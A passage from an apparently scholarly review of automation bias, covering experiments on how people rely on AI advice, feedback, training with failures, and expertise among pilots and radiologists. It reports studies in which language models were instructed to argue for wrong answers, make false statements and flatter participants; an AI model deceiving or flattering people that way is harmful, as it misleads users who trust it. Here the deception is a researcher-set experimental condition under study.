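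They compare a real person with an imaginary rational user, who sees the case, the person's own answer and the aid's answer, and knows how likely each answer is to be right. The rational user then chooses one of the two. The calculation uses four scores:

- The *rational baseline* is the score from always using the better source, the person or the aid, without looking at individual cases.
- The *rational benchmark* is the rational user's expected score.
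- The *best score at the person's own reliance rate* is what the rational user would get if forced to follow the aid exactly as often as the real person did.
- The *actual score* is what the real person got.

The rational user's reliance rate is the appropriate one. Anyone with a higher rate relies too much, and anyone with a lower rate relies too little. The cost of these mistakes has two parts:

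Reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at the person's rate) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Discrimination loss = (best score at the person's rate − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss is the performance lost when people follow the aid too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is the performance lost when they follow it in the wrong cases. Dividing each loss by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline expresses it as a share of what the person and the aid could gain by working together.

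Suppose a person and an aid disagree on 100 yes/no questions. The aid is right on 70 and the person on the other 30. Sixty of the questions are unfamiliar to the person, and the aid is right on 54 of these. The other 40 are familiar, and the aid is right on only 16. A rational user would follow the aid on every unfamiliar question and none of the familiar ones, and get 54 + (40 − 16) = 78 right.

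A real user follows the aid 80 times, in 56 unfamiliar cases and 24 familiar ones. Beyond whether a case is familiar, the user has no sense of when the aid is wrong. The table compares this user with three others.

| | Rational user | Always follows | Real user | Best possible when following 80 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows in unfamiliar cases | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 56 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
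| Follows in familiar cases | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Right answers | 78 | 70 | 70 | 74 |
| Negative consultations | 6 | 30 | 20 | 18 |
| Relative AI reliance | 77% | 100% | 86% | 89% |
| Relative self-reliance | 80% | 0% | 33% | 40% |

The benchmark is 78 and the baseline is 70, so the person and the aid could gain eight right answers by working together. The real user gains none of them. The user loses four by relying on the aid too often (78 − 74) and four by relying on it in the wrong cases (74 − 70), so each loss is 50 percent of the possible gain.

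The rational user still switches from a right answer to wrong advice six times. A researcher who treated negative consultations as proof of automation bias would therefore find bias in a user who could not have done better. The rational user also has the lowest relative AI reliance in the table, because using the aid well means rejecting some advice that happens to be right.

The real user gets the same score as someone who always follows the aid, but the two need different help. All of the second person's loss comes from following too often. Relying on the aid less would help the real user only if the user cut back mainly in familiar cases. If this user cut back evenly in both kinds of case, from 80 to the ideal 60, the score would fall from 70 to 60, because most of the advice the user stopped following would be right. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a step meant to reduce one kind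 of loss will probably affect the other.

### Three published experiments

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three well-known experiments on AI advice, and in each case it changed how the results looked.

Lai and Tan (2019) asked people to spot deceptive hotel reviews with different amounts of help from an AI system. The AI was so much better than the participants that even the rational user gained very little from the participants' own answers. We therefore can't learn much from an experiment like this about whether people combine their judgment with a machine's. Almost every group scored below the baseline, so they would have done better by accepting all of the advice. The framework also helped explain why telling people the AI's accuracy worked better than highlighting words in the review. Both groups lost about the same amount by relying on the AI at the wrong rate, but those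 who knew its accuracy were better at choosing when to follow it.

Bansal and colleagues (2021) used questions from the law school admission test and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI scored higher than people or the AI alone. Explanations did not improve their scores further. They helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, which Bansal and colleagues attributed to over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people in every group relied on the AI more than the rational user would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Helping people see which questions the AI was likely to get wrong could therefore have improved their performance much more than reducing their trust in it.

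Fogliato and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some answered before seeing the AI's prediction and could then revise their answer, while others saw the prediction from the start. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues found that people who answered first came closer to the appropriate reliance rate but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow the AI.

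These results depend on how much the rational user knows. When every case is different, as with hotel reviews or legal questions, researchers cannot observe how often the aid is right in similar cases. For their main results, Guo and colleagues treated the experiment's data as the full truth, which in effect lets the rational user know each answer. Doing the same in the worked example would raise the benchmark from 78 to 100 and the best score from following the aid 80 times to 90. Discrimination would then account for two-thirds of the real user's loss instead of half. So this method can make people look worse at choosing when to follow the aid than they are. Guo and colleagues also repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which avoids the problem, and report that their conclusions held.

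The framework covers the first of the two steps needed to infer automation bias. It can show that people relied on an aid too much and how much worse they did as a result, but not why they relied on it. The real user in the example may have followed the aid in 24 familiar cases without reading them, or may have read them all and believed the aid was as good there as anywhere else. Guo and colleagues also assume that people form their own answer and look at the advice before deciding. Someone who accepts the advice without thinking about the case has no answer of their own to compare it with, which seriously limits the framework's use in studying automation bias.

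### What unaided answers add

To measure how many errors wrong advice causes, researchers need to know how people do on the same questions without that advice. Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*, gave 175 adults two difficult visual tasks: telling apart similar animals, such as leopards and jaguars, and judging which of two photographs showed more people. Real machine learning models generated the advice.

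Everyone answered some questions with advice and some without, and the animals or crowds shown without advice were chosen at random. Because participants served as their own control group, the comparison removes differences between people and is more precise. However, working with advice on one set of pictures may have changed how hard they tried on the next.

| | Animals, no advice | Animals, with advice | Crowds, no advice | Crowds, with advice |
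|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that matched the model's | 50.7% | 84.4% | 50.4% | 77.5% |
| Right answers when the model was right | 59.4% | 90.7% | 72.3% | 90.4% |
| Right answers when the model was wrong | 58.0% | 21.9% | 71.4% | 35.4% |

When the model was wrong about an animal, 78 percent of the answers from people who saw its advice were wrong too. Without advice, 42 percent of answers to such questions were wrong, so the advice accounted for only 36 percentage points of the errors. It also added 36 points in the crowd task, raising errors from 29 to 65 percent.

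This is strong evidence that the advice caused errors, and many of the people it misled would have been right alone. It is weaker evidence of automation bias, because someone who knew how often the models and unaided participants were right might reasonably have followed the models. In ordinary use, the models were right between 72 and 93 percent of the time, depending on the pictures, while unaided participants were right 59 percent of the time on animals and 72 percent on crowds.

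### When the aid is wrong unusually often

In ordinary use, Suresh's models were wrong at most 28 percent of the time, but they were wrong on half of the questions in the experiment. Researchers often raise the error rate this way because a good aid rarely makes mistakes. An experiment with an aid that is wrong 5 percent of the time needs ten times as many answers to observe the same number of errors as one with an aid that is wrong half the time.

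The share of correct advice that researchers choose has a large effect on how useful the aid appears. Across all questions in Suresh's experiment, people with advice were right about 56 percent of the time on animals and 63 percent on crowds, which is worse than they did alone. If the models had been right 80 percent of the time, and people had reacted to right and wrong advice as they did in the experiment, they would have been right about 77 percent of the time on animals and 79 percent on crowds, well above their unaided scores. The advice would have helped if the model was right more than 54 percent of the time on animals and more than 66 percent on crowds. These figures are rough, because the researchers picked the questions by hand and gave half of the wrong recommendations a warning sign, such as a blurry photograph.

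A high error rate can even reverse the best policy. Schemmer's AI system was normally right about 86 percent of the time on hotel reviews, but the researchers chose reviews so that it would be right about half the time. Participants working alone were right about 55 percent of the time. If their accuracy was the same whether or not the AI was right, the AI was right in about 45 percent of their disagreements, so their best policy was never to switch to its answer. At its normal accuracy, it would have been right in about 83 percent of disagreements, and the best policy would have been always to switch. Participants in the group without highlighting switched in about 29 percent of disagreements, which was too often for the reviews they saw but far too rarely for the AI's normal accuracy. Nobody told them how accurate it was. Kahn's cadets faced a similar problem with advice that was right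 half the time.

Frequent errors may also change how people behave. One early failure made participants in the life-support simulation check more carefully, so people who notice that an aid is wrong on every other question will probably become warier than they would be at work. An experiment with many errors can therefore exaggerate the total harm from an aid while underestimating how readily people would accept a rare mistake. Researchers can correct the exaggeration by reporting results for right and wrong advice separately and weighting them by the aid's normal accuracy. The underestimate is harder to correct. Manzey and colleagues dealt with it by having the aid work properly for most of the session and fail once near the end, but this gave them only one useful answer from each person.

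### Patterns that suggest automation bias

Four patterns support the inference, but each has at least one other plausible explanation.

| Pattern | What else could cause it | How to test for that |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice leads to more errors than no advice | Anchoring | Have some people answer before they see the advice, or show the same figure without presenting it as advice |
| People abandon right answers | Reasonable deference, or persuasion by the aid's reasons | Give people evidence that settles the question, and show some of them the advice without reasons |
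| People rely as much on a bad aid as on a good one | Inattention to the task, or no information about accuracy | Pay for right answers, include questions that anyone paying attention would get right, and tell people how accurate the aid is |
| People leave evidence unopened | The evidence was not worth the trouble | Vary the cost of checking and of mistakes |

Anchoring is the tendency for the first piece of information people see to influence their later judgments, even when it is irrelevant. If a random number on the screen would shift an estimate as much as the AI's prediction does, the machine's supposed authority has little to do with the effect. Fogliato's comparison of people who answered before and after seeing the prediction partially tests this. People who answered first came closer to the appropriate reliance rate, so some of what looks like deference to a machine may be an effect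 of seeing any answer first. But answering first may instead have made people look at the case, which would fit the view that people stop checking.

Reasonable deference is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Researchers can calculate what a rational user would do, as Guo and colleagues did, or make deference unreasonable, as Skitka did by telling students that the gauges were always accurate.

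Persuasion matters more now that aids write explanations. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without examining them closely. Someone convinced by an argument may have weighed the information carefully and still reached the wrong conclusion, which is different from accepting an answer because a machine produced it. But in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time when it came without an explanation and 37.7 percent when it came with one, a difference small enough to be chance. Explanations therefore account for little of the wrong advice that people accepted in that experiment, although some people may have made the same mistakes without advice. Researchers can test whether it matters that the adviser is a machine by changing only the adviser's label, as Klingbeil and colleagues did in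 their trust game.

People who click through an experiment without reading will rely on a bad aid as much as on a good one. Suresh and colleagues could not be sure that participants were paying attention, and they paid nothing extra for right answers. But inattention cannot fully explain their results, because people rejected 29 percent of the wrong recommendations and only 10 percent of the right ones, and they rejected wrong recommendations more often when there was a visible warning sign. Attentive people may also treat good and bad aids alike because they have never learned which is which. Researchers can test this only by telling some participants the right answers.

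Leaving available evidence unopened is the behavior closest to the aviation definition of automation bias, which is using the machine's answer in place of other information. But when checking takes a lot of effort and errors are rare, as with the clerk's 10,000 invoices, it could reflect either bias or a reasonable decision not to check.

The life-support simulation addresses more of these alternatives than the other experiments. It included an unaided group, told people to check every diagnosis, provided readings that showed whether the diagnosis was right, and recorded which readings people opened. In the first experiment, the inference of automation bias is strong for the seven people who accepted the wrong diagnosis after skipping a necessary reading. For the 11 who had opened every reading they needed, the records don't show whether they missed the contradiction or saw it and trusted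 the machine.

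## Does learning the true answer correct people's reliance?

If people follow bad advice because they never find out that it was bad, outcome feedback should change how they treat an aid. Researchers can test this by telling only some people the right answers and comparing how the two groups respond to the same advice. In these experiments, feedback has a large effect on how often people follow an aid, but a much smaller effect on whether they follow it in the right cases.

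### Assistants that had always been right or always been wrong

Jones and colleagues ran the most direct test, in four experiments. In the first, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions and rated how sure they were of each answer. For example, they had to choose which would be smoother, a billiard ball or a model of the Earth shrunk to the same size. The students got 49 percent right, no better than guessing.

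Each student then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", the language model GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false statements. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. After each conversation, the student gave a final answer and learned the correct one. In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against the student's original answer, so the share of students who switched is the reliance rate for that question.

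The second experiment repeated the procedure with 128 students who received no feedback.

| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | Switched to its answer in the fifth, with feedback | Switched to its answer in the fifth, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record did not affect how often students followed it. With feedback, they followed it much more often if it had always been right than if it had always been wrong. The evidence for the middle group is weaker because its reliance rate did not differ significantly from either of the others.

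Surprisingly, 61 percent of students still followed an assistant they knew had been wrong all four times before. They had understood the feedback, because they rated this assistant's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. But they felt very unsure about the fifth question, and Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40 percent would have switched by chance. Students may also have thought that the assistant was guessing, in which case it would be wrong four times in a row one time in 16. If so, students who had no idea of the answer would lose nothing by following it.

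### A randomized comparison

The first two experiments took place at different times, so their students may have differed in other ways. In the third, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. They also made it harder for the assistant to change students' minds on the last question. The assistant argued for a wrong answer to the question that the student had answered correctly and felt surest about, with an average confidence of 95 percent. Every switch was therefore a negative consultation, from a right answer to a wrong one.

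Half of the students had no conversation at all. They saw a one-line hint that stated the assistant's answer and gave no reasons.

| | Feedback, always right before | Feedback, always wrong before | No feedback, always right before | No feedback, always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched after a conversation | 67% | 21% | 38% | 48% |
| Switched after a one-line hint | 25% | 6% | 19% | 16% |

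The main result held up. The assistant's record strongly affected students who got feedback, while the differences among those who got none were small enough to be chance. The record also mattered for hints, although hints were much less persuasive overall. People seem to have been learning how often the source was right, which doesn't require a conversation.

The same figures show that feedback also made some students more likely to be misled. Among those whose assistant had always been right, feedback raised the share who gave up a correct answer from 38 to 67 percent. Among those whose assistant had always been wrong, it lowered the share from 48 to 21 percent. With about 50 students in each group, neither change is likely to be due to chance. Averaged across the two kinds of assistant, 44 percent of students switched with feedback and 43 percent without it, so feedback did not reduce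 the total number of people misled.

People who calibrate their reliance to an aid's record will tend to follow a good aid even when it finally fails. In ordinary use, an assistant with a perfect record would probably be right the next time too, and the students who trusted it would gain. Jones and colleagues made every assistant wrong on the last question, so a good record no longer predicted a right answer. A researcher who counted only negative consultations would conclude that feedback had worsened automation bias in the groups with a good assistant, even though those students had drawn a sensible conclusion from what they had seen.

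Students who got feedback also learned that they had been confident but wrong on two of the first four questions. This may have made them more willing to give up another confident answer for the assistant's, at least when the assistant had been right each time.

### Human advisors, and trust that starts high

In the fourth experiment, 263 adults recruited online took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and all received feedback. Each advisor was right in either all or half of the first four conversations. In the fifth conversation, people switched to GPT-5's answer 90 percent of the time if it had always been right and 55 percent of the time if it had been right in half. For human advisors, the figures were 51 and 45 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

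Human advisors may have gained so little from a good record because they explained their answers badly. The researchers assigned them positions to argue, often on questions they knew little about. When arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, compared with about 5 percent for GPT-5. One said that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. A listener who learns that such an advisor was right may reasonably think the advisor was lucky.

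In the first conversation, before the language model had any track record, 83 percent of people switched to its answer when it disagreed with them, compared with 50 percent for human advisors. After the model had built a perfect record, 90 percent switched, which was not a significant increase. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in language models, and that seeing failures lowers this trust more than successes raise it.

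That describes most of their results, but people did gain some trust in a model with a good record. The 83 percent comes mostly from conversations in which the model argued for the truth, which is easier, whereas half of its answers in the last conversation were false. Against a fairer baseline, with right and wrong positions assigned at random, the reliance rate rose from 74 to 90 percent, which was just statistically significant. In the third experiment, students who learned that their assistant had always been right followed it much more often than students who learned nothing, which also suggests that people can gain trust as well as lose it.

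### How far these results reach

Jones and colleagues told the models to persuade people, whereas most errors in everyday use are accidental. Persuasion probably raised the reliance rates. For example, students were more likely to switch if the model flattered them in its first message. But the persuasive prompt does not explain the main pattern, because even with one-line hints, which contained no persuasion, the assistant's record mattered only with feedback.

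The design is a bigger reason for caution, because it removed most of the clues that people might use in place of feedback. Students had been wrong on exactly half of the first four questions, and every assistant agreed with them on half, so they could not use agreement to judge an assistant's accuracy. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants, who were right about 71 percent of the time, did learn something about their advisors without feedback. The finding that people learn nothing about an assistant without feedback therefore applies best to people who do no better than chance at the task.

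Even these students noticed some of the errors. In the first conversation of the second experiment, before anyone had a reason to trust or distrust the assistant, 88 percent of those who disagreed with it switched to its answer when it argued for the truth, compared with 54 percent when it argued for a falsehood. The gap was similar among students without feedback in the third experiment, at 81 percent compared with 48 percent across the first four conversations. When the assistant gave only one-line hints, students were no more likely to switch to true answers than to false ones, so something in the arguments must have helped them tell the difference. The models also made errors easier to notice by conceding in 8 percent of the conversations in which they had to defend a false answer, and almost never otherwise.

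Yet students who had resisted several false claims were just as ready to follow the same assistant on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. If so, feedback helps even people who already suspect an error, because it confirms the error.

The assistants also differed far more than real aids do. Four cases are plenty to tell an assistant that is always right from one that is always wrong. But by the usual statistical standard, it takes 50 to 80 cases to tell an aid that is right 95 percent of the time from one that is right 85 percent of the time, even with feedback on every case. Someone who learns the truth in only one case out of ten, chosen at random, would need 500 to 800 cases.

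Feedback in the experiments was also immediate and certain, which Jones and colleagues acknowledge may be rare outside the laboratory. The students had no money at stake, and all five conversations took place in one session. The older participants in the fourth experiment all received feedback, so the comparison between feedback and no feedback comes entirely from students at one university.

### More reliance, little more accuracy

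Other experiments used aids that gave genuine predictions. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared feedback with a more popular way of building trust, explaining how the system reached its answer. In two experiments, 1,511 online participants estimated the chance that a couple who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. They then saw a model's estimate and could revise their own. The model was right about 79 percent of the time on new cases. Some participants also saw charts of the facts behind its predictions, and some learned after each case what the couple had decided.

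Feedback raised the weight people gave the model's advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations raised it by about half as much or less, and most of these increases were not statistically significant. Ahn and colleagues had expected feedback to make people more accurate as well, because the model was better at the task than the participants were. Feedback reduced participants' errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.05 in the second, though the second reduction could have been due to chance.

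One reason for the small gain is that people with feedback reacted more extremely to the model's estimate. They moved past it in 21 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for people without feedback. Someone who started at 40 percent and saw an estimate of 70 percent might settle on 85 percent. People with feedback also moved away from the model's estimate in 7 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent for people without it.

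Scoring cases one at a time can encourage people to overshoot. Participants could earn up to 50 cents per couple, minus a penalty proportional to the square of their error. Suppose the model correctly estimates that a couple has a 70 percent chance of wanting a second date. If the couple does want one, a person who answered 70 percent earns 45.5 cents, while one who answered 100 percent earns the full 50. The bolder answer earns more seven times in ten, but over many such couples it averages 35 cents, compared with 39.5 for answering 70 percent. People therefore need to see many outcomes to judge whether 70 percent was good advice.

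The accuracy of Ahn's participants suffered mainly when they went at least twice as far as the model's estimate or moved away from it, so overshooting did not always hurt them. People often contradicted the model because they had followed it earlier and then learned that their first estimate had been better. After such an experience, they gave its advice less weight in later cases and often moved in the opposite direction.

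Feedback lowered reliance in an experiment on criminal justice. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) asked 493 online workers to predict whether defendants would be rearrested within three years. Everyone saw a model's predictions. Some workers also learned the real outcomes for the first 15 defendants, but nobody did for the next 15. Among workers whose model had usually disagreed with them on hard cases, final answers for the second 15 defendants matched the model's prediction 66 percent of the time if they had received feedback earlier and 76 percent if they had not.

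The two results are less contradictory than they look, because people in both experiments adjusted to the predictions they saw. Fogliato and colleagues built two models and chose ten of the first 15 cases because the models gave opposite predictions. One of the two had to be wrong each time, so the prediction that participants saw was right only about half the time on those ten cases. Feedback therefore gave them a poor impression of the aid, while Ahn's participants saw a much better one. But the model in Fogliato's rearrest study was right 66 percent of the time on an ordinary mix of defendants, so people who judged it by those first 15 cases would have rated it too low.

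Feedback also removed agreement with the model as a false source of confidence. Without feedback, people whose model agreed with them on five of the ten hard cases were 0.38 points more confident in their own predictions, on a five-point scale, than people whose model agreed on only one. Among people who got feedback, agreement had no detectable effect on confidence. This is one of the clearer benefits of feedback in the literature, although Fogliato and colleagues excluded 369 of their 862 recruits for failing attention checks.

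Guo and colleagues' distinction between the two kinds of loss helps explain why reliance changes more than accuracy. People learn from feedback how often the aid is right, which helps them follow it at a suitable rate. To follow it in the right cases, they also need to know what its errors have in common, which they can seldom work out from a handful of outcomes. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students whose assistant had always been right had no errors to learn from, and they followed it 96 percent of the time when its last answer was false.

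### Training people with failures

Trainers can make an aid fail during practice, when the instructor knows the right answer and a mistake does no damage. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 24 engineering students in the life-support simulation. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. During practice, half of them also saw it miss two of ten faults, and the researchers told them afterward how well they had detected the faults themselves. The other half practiced with an aid that worked perfectly.

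In the test that followed, the aid detected nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Eighty percent of the students who had only been warned missed it too, compared with 18 percent of those who had already seen the aid fail. After this one real failure, the warned group caught up. When the aid missed another fault later in the session, 22 percent of the warned group missed it, compared with 18 percent of the other group.

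At the end, the aid gave a false diagnosis. Almost three-quarters of the students accepted it, and the two groups did about equally badly. Those who had practiced with missed alarms checked the instruments more often while the aid was silent (about 19 clicks a minute, compared with 14), but they were no more thorough when it offered a diagnosis. On average, students opened about 60 percent of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis.

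Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from their laboratory with the opposite result. Students who had met false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not watch the instruments more closely when no alarm sounded. People seem to learn to distrust the particular kind of failure they have seen, rather than the whole machine. This is sensible if the machine's functions differ in reliability, but it leaves people exposed to failures they haven't met. The same would apply to loan officers who see only the outcomes of approved loans.

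Two years later, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is too pessimistic about training in which people see the aid fail, at least for omission errors. Few of the students who had seen the aid miss a fault missed the next one. The size of the effect is uncertain because the analysis included only 23 students, but those who had seen a failure did much better than those who had only been warned.

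The debugging exercise by He and colleagues was less successful. Their system was right on eight in ten hotel reviews in the main task, but on only half of the practice examples. After the exercise, participants switched to its answer in 28 percent of disagreements, down from 34 percent. They accepted correct advice less often (30 percent, down from 38) and were no better at rejecting wrong advice. Their accuracy fell from 67 to 63 percent. Reliance fell most among people who saw the system's worst examples first.

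Those figures compare the same people before and after the exercise, so the change could have other causes, such as fatigue. A control group judged the same eight practice reviews without feedback, and He and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups. So the exercise clearly failed to help, but the evidence that it did harm is weak. Participants had also underrated the system from the beginning, estimating that it was right on about six reviews in ten.

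Training with failures therefore suits some users better than others. The engineering students had been following a reliable aid too readily, so more suspicion was useful. The participants in He's study already trusted their system too little, so a representative sample of outcomes would have helped them more than a selection of errors.

### When people drop a good aid after an error

People can misjudge an aid's accuracy even when they can see every error. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), 107 online workers checked a system that drew boxes around faces in photographs. They could see whether each box was around a face, so they needed no outcome feedback. The system was right on 80 percent of the images in each of three rounds, but the workers' estimates of its accuracy fell between the first round and the third.

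Some workers only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also had to fix the boxes. Those who fixed the boxes were more likely to think the system had got worse. Honeycutt and colleagues say that correcting the system lowered trust in it, as they found in an earlier version of the experiment. The expanded version supports this less clearly, because trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups and the difference in estimated accuracy was borderline. Correction also had no such effect in a related task, in which people adjusted the words a system treated as most relevant to a topic. That task had no single right answer, so people may have felt they were expressing a preference rather than fixing a mistake.

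The kind of errors an aid makes matters, as well as the number. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) gave people aids that were equally accurate but failed on different cases. One aid made its errors where most people also went wrong, another where most people were right, and a third at random. The tasks were guessing people's ages from photographs, predicting whether defendants would commit another crime, and predicting whether people would want a second date. Participants judged 25 cases with feedback on their own answers and the aid's, then another 25 without feedback.

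Although people had seen the outcome of all 25 cases in the first part, they rated the aid with humanlike errors as more accurate and were more likely to accept its advice when it disagreed with them. The feedback had not stopped them from holding the other aid's more obvious errors against it. This mistake matters because an aid that fails on easy cases can be more helpful. People can catch its errors themselves, and it is right in many of the cases they find hard. In these experiments, such an aid improved people's accuracy slightly more, since it disagreed with them more often, but they achieved a much smaller share of the improvement its advice made possible.

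However, giving up on an aid after an error is sometimes reasonable, depending largely on when the error comes. Suppose someone who is right 70 percent of the time starts using a new aid, which they think is equally likely to be right 95 percent or 60 percent of the time. Before seeing any results, they should expect it to be right about 78 percent of the time, so it is worth following. The table gives the accuracy they should expect after its first error, assuming they learn every outcome and update their beliefs by the rules of probability.

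| Right answers before the first error | Expected accuracy after the error | Still better than the person alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | No |
| 3 | 72% | Yes, slightly |
| 10 | 92% | Yes |

An error in any of the first three cases is enough to make this person stop following the aid, but an error after ten successes hardly matters. Even if the aid is the excellent one, some users will see an early error and reasonably, but mistakenly, stop following it. Many of Dietvorst's participants went further than this calculation would justify and rejected a model even after seeing it do better than a human forecaster.

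More feedback would correct the unlucky users' mistake. In the example, someone who saw the aid fail on the first case needs to see only three successes before it becomes worth following again. But they have to keep comparing its answers with the outcomes after they have stopped using them. Ahn's participants did this automatically, because the model's estimate appeared in every case whether or not they wanted it. An employee who turns an aid off after early errors won't know what it would have advised on later cases, even if they learn every outcome.

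## Do expertise and experience protect against automation bias?

Experts can sometimes tell from the case itself that an aid is wrong. A radiologist who recognizes a harmless variation in a blood vessel can dismiss a software warning about it without knowing how accurate the software has been. But long experience in a job does not guarantee this kind of knowledge, and working with a machine for years may mainly teach people to expect it to be right.

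Explanations of automation bias lead to different predictions about expertise and experience. If people follow wrong advice because they stop checking it, expertise should help them check faster and notice more errors, while long use of a reliable aid should make them check less. If the main problem is that people rarely learn when the machine was wrong, experience should protect those who see how their decisions turn out, but may only make others more confident.

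If most reliance is reasonable, experts should follow aids less often because they have less to gain. Suppose an aid is right 85 percent of the time, a novice 60 percent and an expert 90 percent, and neither person can tell when the aid is wrong. The novice does best by always following the aid and the expert by always ignoring it, so the novice will make many commission errors and the expert none. If the aid were right 95 percent of the time, the expert should follow it too, and would lose five percentage points of accuracy by ignoring it. So evidence that experts rely on aids less is not enough to show that they are better protected against automation bias.

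### Airline pilots and a false fire warning

The earliest evidence comes from professional pilots. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flights, the researchers reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When the warning system falsely signaled a fire, nearly all the pilots shut down the engine.

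The pilots knew where else to look, so ignorance does not explain this error. They may have made it partly because, on an aircraft with several engines, shutting down a healthy one is usually much less dangerous than leaving a burning one running. A pilot who is short of time therefore has a good reason to shut the engine down before checking.

In the 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, pilots who described their decisions were likely to remember expected signs that had not been there. Expertise may contribute to this mistake, because a pilot who knows what normally accompanies a fire can fill in the missing signs. Pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. However, the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Because everyone in the study was a trained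 pilot, it shows that training does not eliminate automation bias, but it cannot show how much training helps.

### Radiologists at three levels of experience

Two experiments on medical images compared people with different amounts of experience. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI system but that the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were correct, which made the system look reliable, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

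In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 brain scans. They read each scan once with an AI system's marks and once without. On some scans, the system marked an aneurysm that was not there.

| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly with right advice | Mammograms rated correctly with wrong advice | Brain scans rated normal without AI | The same scans rated normal with a false AI mark |
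|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63% | 63% |

In the mammogram study, experience made a large difference when the advice was wrong but little when it was right. Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after wrong advice. The lead researcher told RSNA that this was surprising (*AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*).

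Nobody rated the mammograms without advice, so these figures compare only right advice with wrong advice and cannot show which group the wrong advice harmed more. Suppose the very experienced radiologists would have rated 75 percent of these images correctly on their own, and the inexperienced ones 40 percent. Wrong advice would then have lowered the very experienced group's score by about 30 percentage points and the inexperienced group's by about 20. If their unaided scores were 65 and 50 percent, the losses would be about 20 and 30 points instead.

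If the mammogram percentages apply to the last 40 images, the inexperienced radiologists were right on about 62 percent of them, counting both right and wrong advice, and the very experienced ones on about 71 percent. Anyone who accepted every suggestion would have been right on 70 percent. The inexperienced group made the most errors after wrong advice, but would still have scored about eight percentage points higher by always following the system.

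Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow the system when it suggested too high a category. On Dratsch and colleagues' measure of this bias, they averaged 4.0, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones. Some of this may be caution, since calling a healthy woman back for more tests is usually a smaller mistake than missing a cancer, and a radiologist who is unsure has more reason to choose the higher category.

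The aneurysm study provides better evidence that experience protects people, because it includes unaided readings. Without AI, all three groups rated about the same share of these scans as normal, so greater skill at reading these scans doesn't explain why the very experienced readers resisted the false marks. They may have recognized what the system had marked, such as a widening where a small artery branches off or an artery that splits and rejoins. But each group seems to have had only three readers, so one person who was unusually resistant to the AI's marks could have changed the result.

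Both studies tested how people respond when software flags something. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an eye-tracking study that included cancers the AI failed to flag. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 breast screenings with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, they found a median of 71 percent without the prompts and 39 percent with them. The readers were working screening professionals, so their expertise did not prevent omission errors. However, the study included unusually many AI errors and did not compare readers with different levels of experience.

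### Pathologists with ten seconds to decide

Rosbach and colleagues also used their tumor-cell experiment to test whether time pressure makes automation bias worse. The 28 pathology experts judged half of the images under a ten-second countdown per image.

The researchers tried to separate automation bias from anchoring. A common type of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25 percent tumor cells. They counted automation bias only when an expert's estimate moved from the correct side of that threshold to the wrong side after a wrong AI estimate. They measured anchoring as any shift toward the AI's number, even if the expert's estimate stayed on the same side. An expert who moved from 60 to 45 percent after seeing an AI estimate of 30 would show anchoring but not automation bias.

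| | No time pressure | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Weight of the expert's first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight of the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |

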